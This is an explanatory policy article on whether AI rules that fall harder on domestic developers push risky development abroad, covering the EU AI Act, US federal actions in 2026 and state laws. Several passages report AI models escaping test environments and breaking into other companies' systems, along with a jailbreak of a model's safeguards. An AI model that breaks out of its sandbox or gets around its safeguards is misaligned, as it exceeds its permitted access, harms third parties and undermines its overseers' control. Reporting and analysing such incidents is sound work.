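# Regulatory arbitrage by foreign AI providers: do rules that fall harder on domestic developers push risky development offshore?

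## What is a conformity route, and when does it favour foreign providers?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that a lighter rule applies, without changing the substance of the activity. Companies have long done it with taxes and banking rules. The newer worry about AI is that a government puts safety duties on developers within its borders, foreign developers sell to the same customers under lighter duties, and the riskiest work gradually moves to wherever oversight is weakest. This worry assumes both that the rules are lighter for foreign firms and that the difference changes where dangerous development happens. Each claim needs its own evidence.

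A government outside the United States and China that regulates only domestic developers leaves out the great majority of notable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, attributes 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2 percent to China (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### How a product reaches a regulated market

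For many products, the maker must show that the product meets legal requirements before it can be sold. This procedure is called conformity assessment. The EU's 2024 AI Act builds on the EU's existing system, in which the maker finds out which laws apply, checks the product against them, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. According to the European Commission, the product may go on sale in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only after these steps.

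Makers can assess some products themselves, but for others they must hire a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU government has designated to assess products. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, outside assessment is typical for higher-risk goods such as medical devices and machinery, and the notified body's four-digit number must then appear next to the CE marking. To show that a product complies, many makers follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, a maker may instead use national standards or its own specifications, but it must then explain in more detail how the product complies.

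A conformity route is the procedure a provider may follow, and the evidence it must supply, to reach a market. Two firms can legitimately take different routes to the same customers. European Union lawmakers choose from a standard range of procedures when they write a product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirmed that some makers of products containing high-risk AI may rely on harmonised standards without going to a notified body. Such differences depend on the type of product, but a route favours foreign providers when the difference depends on the provider's location.

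In the AI Act, "conformity assessment" refers only to high-risk AI systems. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products by other firms, have separate duties. These providers still have a route to market, since they must give regulators some evidence and regulators must decide what they will accept.

### Who answers for the product

The European Commission's *Article 3* lists the AI Act's names for the firms involved. Suppose a company in Seoul develops software that ranks job applicants and offers it to German employers under its own name. The Seoul company is the provider, and would be even if it had someone else develop the software or offered it for free. If a Hamburg firm is the first to offer the software in the EU, that firm is the importer. The Seoul company can also appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative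 in the EU to hold its documents and answer to regulators on its behalf.

These roles matter because a regulator can inspect a firm in Hamburg far more easily than one in Seoul. But they do not cover every case. The Act's definition of an importer refers to AI systems but not models. A provider that sells access directly over the internet may have no importer. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can spread through a market without a local firm selling it.

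### Text, route and enforcement

The rules can favour a foreign provider through their wording, through the proof that regulators accept, or through the way regulators enforce them.

A law has an asymmetry in text when it exempts foreign firms. For example, a country might require every AI developer headquartered there to pass an outside safety audit before releasing a general-purpose AI model. A domestic laboratory would have to pay for the audit and wait four months. A laboratory abroad could legally offer a comparable model to the same customers as soon as it finished testing, because the requirement would not apply to it.

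When conformity routes are asymmetric, the law covers both domestic and foreign firms, but the foreign firm can prove compliance more easily. Suppose two firms make software that reads chest X-rays. The domestic firm must let a notified body inspect its development records and retest the software. The foreign firm can give the regulator a certificate from its home country, where firms assess themselves. Hospitals see the same mark on both products, although only the domestic one has been independently examined.

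Unequal enforcement doesn't show up in the text of a law. If two chatbot companies, one domestic and one foreign, both fail to report a serious incident, the regulator can fine the domestic company and collect the money. If the foreign company has no office, staff or bank account in the country, it can ignore the regulator and keep its users. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, expect this kind of evasion where governments lack the technical capacity or political will to stop it, especially when enforcement requires cooperation across borders.

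The three are worth keeping apart because fixing one can create another. A legislature can extend its audit rule to foreign laboratories by changing a sentence, but if nobody can make those laboratories comply, the gap in text becomes a gap in enforcement. An asymmetry can also run the other way, since a foreign provider that must find and pay an authorised representative bears a cost that its domestic rival does not. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that the drafters of the AI Act wanted providers inside and outside the EU to be on the same footing, but argues that firms can still find openings.

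### What counts as arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage is a firm's response to an asymmetry in the rules. The standard treatment is the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's "Regulatory Arbitrage" (2010). In the abstract, reprinted by TaxProf Blog (2010), Fleischer locates the opportunity in "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". The parties restructure the deal to reduce their regulatory costs without changing its underlying economics much. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. Its business is the same in either place, and the move makes sense as long as the savings exceed the extra transaction costs.

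The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term more narrowly, for cases "where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules". An AI developer that moves its engineers, computers and training runs to a country without safety rules clearly fits this definition. It is doubtful whether the move fits Fleischer's, because so much of the substance has moved as well. If the developer instead leaves everyone where they are and has a foreign subsidiary release the model under the subsidiary's name, Fleischer's definition fits exactly, but the report's fits badly because only the paperwork has gone abroad.

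Pollman gives a real example of arbitrage on paper. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman also borrows the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal categories and can happen inside one country. Fleischer's definition covers both.

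For AI safety, it matters a good deal whether a firm changes its paperwork or moves its laboratory abroad. A change of paperwork may free dangerous work from the rules while leaving it in the same building, and the home government can respond by redrafting the rules. Once the laboratory has moved, the home government can no longer send inspectors. Neither definition covers a firm that was always foreign and sells under the lighter rules it finds, because it has not arranged anything to get them, but its advantage over domestic firms is just as large.

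### Risk in the product and risk in the making

Some dangers come with the product. A model that gives workable instructions for making a poison does so in every country where people can use it, and a government can test for that before sale wherever the model comes from. Other dangers, called development-stage risks, arise before any sale, while the developer is training, testing or internally using the model. For instance, thieves might copy a model from badly guarded servers, or a model with broad access to its developer's computers might do damage there that staff fail to notice.

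A rule that applies at the point of sale is well suited to dangers that come with the product, but it can miss the development stage. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this problem to assumptions that AI law has inherited from product law: that development is over before deployment begins, that harm comes from use by outsiders, and that duties start at market entry. These assumptions are unreliable inside an AI company, where staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and a model in internal use may be able to change code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper point to other industries where oversight starts before the sale: nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the American regulator before they begin testing.

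Some AI laws apply at the development stage. Kwon and Casper find that recent laws in California and New York require summaries of internal use, and that the AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for itself. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its definition of putting a system into service refers to "own use in the Union". A system that a foreign developer uses only in its own offices abroad would seem to fall outside the second definition, while the same system used by a European developer in its offices in the Union would fall inside it.

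A government can try to extend its reach by making sales conditional on how the provider developed the model. This is a process rule, which covers how a product was made rather than what the finished product is like. It works only as well as the government can check what happened in a laboratory in another country.

### Relocation, displacement and non-entry

If a rule does fall harder on domestic developers, three different things might follow, and public argument often runs them together.

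*Relocation* means that a developer moves abroad. Development-stage risk moves with it, and the product may come back as an import. Firms don't automatically relocate to escape stricter laws, because moving changes more than the laws they face. Pollman lists investors, skilled workers and executives' personal preferences among the reasons firms stay.

*Displacement* means that foreign rivals take the developer's customers. The developer stays where it is, but revenue shifts to its rivals, and investment presumably follows. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the home market, this requires rivals to face lighter rules, since rivals under the same rules face the same delay. In other countries, it can happen even when the home market's rules apply equally to everyone, because a developer whose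 home government regulates its training bears that cost in every market where it competes.

*Non-entry* means that a firm withholds its product from the regulated market. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. Such decisions do not move development, so a delayed launch is poor evidence of relocation. Residents of the regulated market avoid the product's dangers and lose its benefits, but the risk from developing it is unchanged.

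Firms may instead comply, sometimes worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU required them.

### The dispute

Opponents of strict domestic rules argue that these rules hand the work to less careful developers abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of such arguments in order to rebut them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The following month, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025 but did not enact, said that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The most serious version of the argument is that a country's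 restraint could make the world less safe. That depends on whether other developers gain from the restraint and whether they take fewer precautions.

Abiri replies that the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight, and cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulation proved too strict. Abiri also argues that any lead gained by deregulating would be short-lived, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty.

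The point about motive proves little, because a company can profit from a warning that happens to be true. The point about short leads is stronger, but it supports both sides. If foreign developers are only months behind, there is less to gain from racing them, but customers who dislike a regulated domestic model will also soon find a foreign substitute, which makes displacement easier. Abiri's figures are stronger evidence against deregulation as a national strategy than against the fear of losing customers.

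Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments and companies have to trade the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of regulatory fragmentation. A government that tolerates differences between national rules leaves room for arbitrage. If it instead holds every foreign product to its own rules, providers may build a separate version for each country or stay out of the market, and either way they lose some of the economies of scale that come from selling one model everywhere. Common international rules would ease both problems, but Lancieri and co-authors expect them only among groups of countries with similar interests, and Bengio and colleagues add that coordination limits national sovereignty and can take years to negotiate. The argument rests on a stylised model and on the history of competition, privacy and intellectual property law, so it does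 not measure how large either risk is for AI.

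## Does the EU AI Act treat foreign providers more lightly?

The text of the EU's AI Act mostly treats foreign and European providers equally, as its drafters intended. Where it treats them differently, it is usually stricter on the foreign firm. The remaining opportunities for arbitrage involve who can check a foreign firm's claims and what a developer does before it sells anything.

### From Seoul to the German market

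In the current text, published in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places an AI system on the Union market or puts one into service there, whatever its home country. That includes the Seoul company whose software ranks job applicants for German employers.

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the Seoul company has to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and show that it meets them. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most uses on the list, including recruitment, without a notified body. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical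 device, follows the procedure in that product's own law. These rules apply wherever the provider is based, so a Munich company with the same software would also assess itself.

Article 39 could later create a difference in treatment. It lets assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, provided they meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. If the EU interpreted "equivalent" loosely, a foreign provider might get certified more easily at home.

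After the assessment, the Seoul and Munich companies each sign a declaration of conformity, display a digital CE marking, and enter themselves and their software in an EU database. Under the European Commission's *Article 22*, the Seoul company must also appoint its authorised representative before its software reaches the market. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* (2024), a law firm's guide, the representative must verify the technical documentation and make sure that the provider and the system are registered.

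A Hamburg firm that imports the software must itself ensure that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment, prepared the documentation and appointed a representative. It must also ensure that the software bears the CE marking and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions, and it must keep the main papers for ten years.

The Act would still apply if the Seoul company kept the software in Korea and the German employer sent over the applications and got back only a ranked list. This is because Article 2 also covers foreign providers and users of AI whose output is used in the EU. Freshfields gives almost the same example, an Asian recruitment company that uses AI to write a report on candidates for an EU customer.

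The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that the output rule exists partly to stop firms from sending European data abroad for processing and taking back the result, but that it could catch much more. If someone made a single AI-generated item in India and shared it on European social media, the original provider could be in scope. The Commission has written that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own, but other guidance suggests that a provider cannot simply rely on its terms of use. Slaughter and May expects that this uncertainty could lead some providers to delay features, or withhold whole products, from European customers. The rule therefore burdens foreign firms, and the likely result is that some stay out of the European market.

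Set side by side, the duties for recruitment software look like this:

| Step | Provider in Munich | Provider in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the high-risk requirements and keep a technical file | Required | Required |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Required | Required |
| Registration in the EU database | By the provider | By the provider or its representative |
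| Authorised representative (Article 22) | Not required | Required before sale |
| Importer's checks (Article 23) | None | Required if an EU firm imports the software |
| Highest fine for breaching these duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same |

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the July 2026 amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment. Providers in Seoul and Munich get the same delay. But until the end of 2027 nobody can observe whether the equally worded duties lead to equal treatment, and the only evidence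 on enforcement comes from general-purpose models.

### General-purpose models

The separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that a provider must publish a summary of its training content and adopt a copyright policy. Freshfields notes that the copyright requirement applies even if the training took place outside the EU. The provider must also document the model and give information to firms that build on it.

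Under the Act, providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

In July 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a provider places a model on the market when it offers the model for download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. Selling through a website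 in California therefore does not exempt a provider. Under Article 54, a foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

| Duty | Provider in the EU | Provider outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for firms that build on the model | Required, with an open-source exemption | The same |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required |
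| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Required for systemic-risk models | The same |
| Authorised representative (Article 54) | Not required | Required, with an open-source exemption |

The open-source exemption covers models whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them, and whose weights and basic technical details are public. It does not cover models with systemic risk. The wording treats a developer in Lyon and one in Shenzhen the same, but the effect differs because French officials can easily locate the Lyon developer, while the Shenzhen developer does not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

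Slaughter and May draw attention to distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" and picks up many of its abilities with far less computation. Under the guidelines, the computation that went into the teacher does not count towards the student's total. A distilled model could therefore be powerful but stay below the threshold and keep the exemption, unless the Commission used its separate power to designate it as a systemic risk. The Commission also relies heavily on providers' own estimates of their training computation, which it can hardly verify for a data centre on another continent.

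A different provision moves responsibility from a model's maker to its customer. Suppose an American laboratory releases a model, and a Singapore company builds it into a tutoring app that it sells in Spain. The laboratory would ordinarily count as the model's provider, because its model has reached the EU market inside the app. But if the laboratory's licence clearly rules out use in the EU, the Singapore company becomes the provider of the model as well as the app, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a Madrid company that ignored the licence.

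This is the closest the regime's text comes to favoring foreign developers. The laboratory has no duties, while the company that sells the app must document a model that it did not train and may know little about. If the model carries systemic risk, that company would also have to evaluate and secure it. In practice the rule may work mainly as a deterrent, since few European firms would want such duties for the sake of one component. But if a firm goes ahead anyway, the people who could make the model safer have no obligation to do so. The laboratory must also openly give up the EU market, so fewer developers will find the arrangement attractive.

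### Who checks a foreign firm's claims?

If the Seoul company sells subscriptions from its own website, it has no importer, and nobody makes the checks that the Hamburg firm makes. Freshfields suggest that when an online platform resells software, the way the parties structure the sale and delivery may determine whether its EU affiliate counts as an importer. This gives firms some freedom to avoid having an importer.

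This gap is easy to overstate, because no importer checks the Munich company's software either. A foreign provider without an importer is in the same legal position as a domestic one, except that it must also appoint a representative. But the authorities do lose a firm within easy reach that they could question or fine.

An importer, where there is one, has to make sure that the assessment took place and that the file exists, but it does not have to run the software. The Hamburg firm could therefore pass a product that the Seoul company had tested carelessly but documented neatly. The Act forbids an importer to go ahead when it has sufficient reason to think that a system breaks the rules or that the papers are false, but an importer that never tests anything will seldom have such a reason. Authorities can run their own laboratory tests. As in the case without an importer, the Munich company's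 self-assessment gets no closer look before sale than the Seoul company's. The difference comes after sale, when an inspector with doubts can visit the Munich company but has to write to the one in Seoul.

Under *Article 22*, a foreign provider's mandate to its representative must allow authorities to address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". The representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the authorities why. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that representatives can themselves be fined. But they are mostly liable for their own failings, so a representative that checked the documents, answered the authorities and resigned when it discovered a breach did its job, even if the provider's software harmed people. EU medical-device law goes further and can make the representative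 jointly liable with a foreign manufacturer for a defective device.

The representative's exposure to fines looks even smaller for general-purpose models. The penalty clause that Friedl cites refers to representatives' duties under Article 22, which concerns high-risk systems. Article 101, the separate clause on fines for general-purpose models, refers to providers. A representative for a foreign model developer must still resign and report a breach, but fear of a fine seems to play little part in making it do so.

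The consequences are harsher when a provider appoints no representative. Friedl explains that authorities must restrict or prohibit the product if the provider does not fix this, and that the provider may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These sanctions work well against a company with European customers and bank accounts. The GDPR also relies on representatives for foreign firms, so its record helps show how much representatives achieve.

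### Research and in-house use

Two exemptions in the Act bear on development-stage risk. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Yew and colleagues expect firms to stretch such exemptions. They cite Japan, which used a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year for "research". An AI company could likewise describe commercially useful work as science, and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise.

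Whether the EU AI Act treats foreign providers more lightly became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts that, according to OpenAI's report on the incident, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. The incident raised the question of whether the Act applied to a model that OpenAI had never released.

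Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they never release publicly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would cover in-house use. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that duties on the most advanced models last "across the entire lifecycle", from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computation threshold, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. This duty can fall due during training, which suggests that the Act covers models before their release.

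The case against coverage starts from the Act's structure. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. He sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not clearly cover a model that escapes from the laboratory, since it seems to mean trials that a developer plans outside the laboratory.

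Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, is ambiguous about whether the duties on models cover the most dangerous in-house models. It states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The second sentence could be an exception to the first, which would cover the most dangerous in-house models, or a reminder about models already on the market.

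Whether the Act covers in-house use depends largely on what counts as one model. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. If a laboratory sells one version and keeps a more capable variant for its own staff, the variant is arguably part of a model already on the market, so the duties apply to it too. This would cover a good deal of in-house use, but not a model from a new training run of which no version has ever been sold. It also doesn't settle the case that concerns Andrš most, in which a company uses AI to build its next AI. The company could call that research, while critics would call it the most consequential deployment of all.

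Incident reporting has the same weakness. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model broke into a company's servers but did little there, the break-in might not meet this definition, even if it was an alarming sign of what the model could do.

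For models, the EU AI Act favours foreign developers less than it first appears. A Paris laboratory that trains a model and never sells it can invoke the same exemptions as a laboratory in San Francisco. For AI systems, the Paris laboratory's own use is in scope, while the San Francisco laboratory's probably is not unless the output is used in the EU. But the heavy duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses, which do not include an ordinary coding assistant for a laboratory's staff. Under the Act's wording, the Paris laboratory would therefore gain little by moving its research to California, though the move might put it further from inspectors.

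### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and the Office can fine a company for refusing an information request alone.

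The staff is small for the task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking how they protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler found the Office "very cooperative" before August and more demanding since. Risto Uuk of the Future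 of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said information requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act alone.

Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI, a US company, failed to file a required report on an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The reporting duty applied at the time, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

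The Office does not seem to be easier on foreign providers, since its known targets are all foreign. But they are also the easiest foreign firms to pursue. Both have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published accounts of their own incidents, and have European customers to lose. A developer that discloses nothing gives the Office much less to work with, and may look better behaved than one that publishes its incidents. Neither Bloomberg's report nor Soares's account establishes how the Office treats Chinese providers, whose open-weight models would be a harder test.

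The Office's strongest sanction is to restrict a model's availability. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin agrees that this is one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. The sanction is also weaker against open-weight models. The Office can tell the developer to stop offering the weights in Europe and press the websites that host them, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that gives its model away may also have no European revenue for the Office to threaten.

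## Which other AI rules fall mainly on domestic developers?

The EU tries to hold foreign and domestic providers to the same duties. Elsewhere, AI rules that burden domestic developers more are easier to find, although few openly exempt foreigners. The clearest case is the United States, where in 2026 the government held back the strongest American models while Chinese open-weight models stayed freely available. South Korea's AI law covers foreign firms, but its fines are too small to deter the large ones. China puts heavy duties on its own chatbot companies, but it also blocks foreign services that break its rules, so foreign firms gain little advantage. British copyright law depends on where a developer trains its model, and a British company can benefit from that as easily as a foreign one.

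### Federal measures in the United States

The text of the first American measure of 2026 treats domestic and foreign developers alike. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and refers only to "AI developers", so a laboratory in Hangzhou could volunteer a model on the same terms as one in San Francisco.

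Ten days later, on 12 June, the government turned to compulsion. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

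The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had the most to lose. If the account is accurate, the order denied Anthropic's customers a capability they could already get from its competitors.

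*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, describes what followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. At the end of the month the Commerce Department lifted the directive, and on 1 July Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. The European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

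The asymmetry is in the order's text, and it is extreme because the order applied to a single named company. Its stated targets were foreign users, but the burden fell on an American developer. Export controls work on technology that a government can stop from leaving the country, and a model trained and hosted in China was never in the United States. A hospital in Ohio could not use Fable 5 for almost three weeks, but the order did not stop it from using a Chinese model.

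Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that two White House offices had then asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave around 20 companies access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It objected in a blog post, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the request delayed it by 13 days.

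No law obliged OpenAI to agree. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the company had little choice after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the steps add up to a licensing system that has no published standards and that Congress never authorised. The administration can point to the June order, which explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Whatever one calls the system, it relies on pressuring companies that the government can hurt.

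### The exemption for open models

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it says nothing in it restricts open models after release.

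The exemption therefore depends on whether a model is open or closed, and an American company that publishes its weights gets the same exemption as a Chinese one. In practice, the split between open and closed models is nearly the same as the split between Chinese and American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that there was "a huge overlap" between the leading open models and the leading Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Policy*, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want".

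Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy saw less of a problem, because the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. It rests on voluntary cooperation before release, and another source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese laboratories do not care about. Hoefer is right that the framework does not suit Chinese models. Officials were considering adding open models to it, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, but that would mostly bring in American open-weight developers and could leave Chinese ones unaffected. The asymmetry is hard to remove because a voluntary scheme whose only penalty is official displeasure will bind domestic firms more tightly than foreign ones, however officials define its scope.

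The exemption may not help American developers of open models much. Fortune (2026) reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed products that look "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

The framework may also affect what a laboratory does before release. According to Fortune, developers are to keep the submitted model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the 30-day review, and employees' access would be limited. If the final rules work this way, they would affect internal use, which Kwon and Casper found most AI law does not cover, but only for a month and only at companies that volunteer. The rest of the development process would not change. Chatham House makes a similar point about the June restrictions, arguing that restricting a model just before its release does not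 control or slow frontier development.

### The audit commitments

The commitments that six American companies made in the autumn come closer to development-stage risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of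 each company's board should have met by then to review compliance.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed these dates would break a promise to the White House but no law. How much the promise burdens a company depends on what the auditors may see and whom they tell. Still, the signatories have to pay for an outside audit that their foreign rivals can skip. No Chinese developer signed, and the accord sets no conditions for selling in the American market.

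Washington does treat Chinese developers harshly in other ways. It restricts their access to advanced chips, which limits how much computing power they can buy, and has been cracking down on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. That would be a far heavier burden than OpenAI's 13 days. But while chip controls can delay a Chinese model, they do not require anyone to test it, and they have no effect on a model that is already online.

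Federal rules have placed few limits on models once their weights are public. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). For two months there was talk of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions, but as of mid-October this had not happened (Zhou, 2026, in the newsletter *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Not all American software companies want it to happen. Their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, has urged lawmakers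 to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### California and New York

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, target the most powerful AI models, and neither exempts foreign developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, finds that both place duties only on model developers, not on computing providers or auditors. Developers must publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophic harm and take steps to reduce it. Outside audits are optional in both states, although California requires developers to disclose whether they used one. Illinois has since approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

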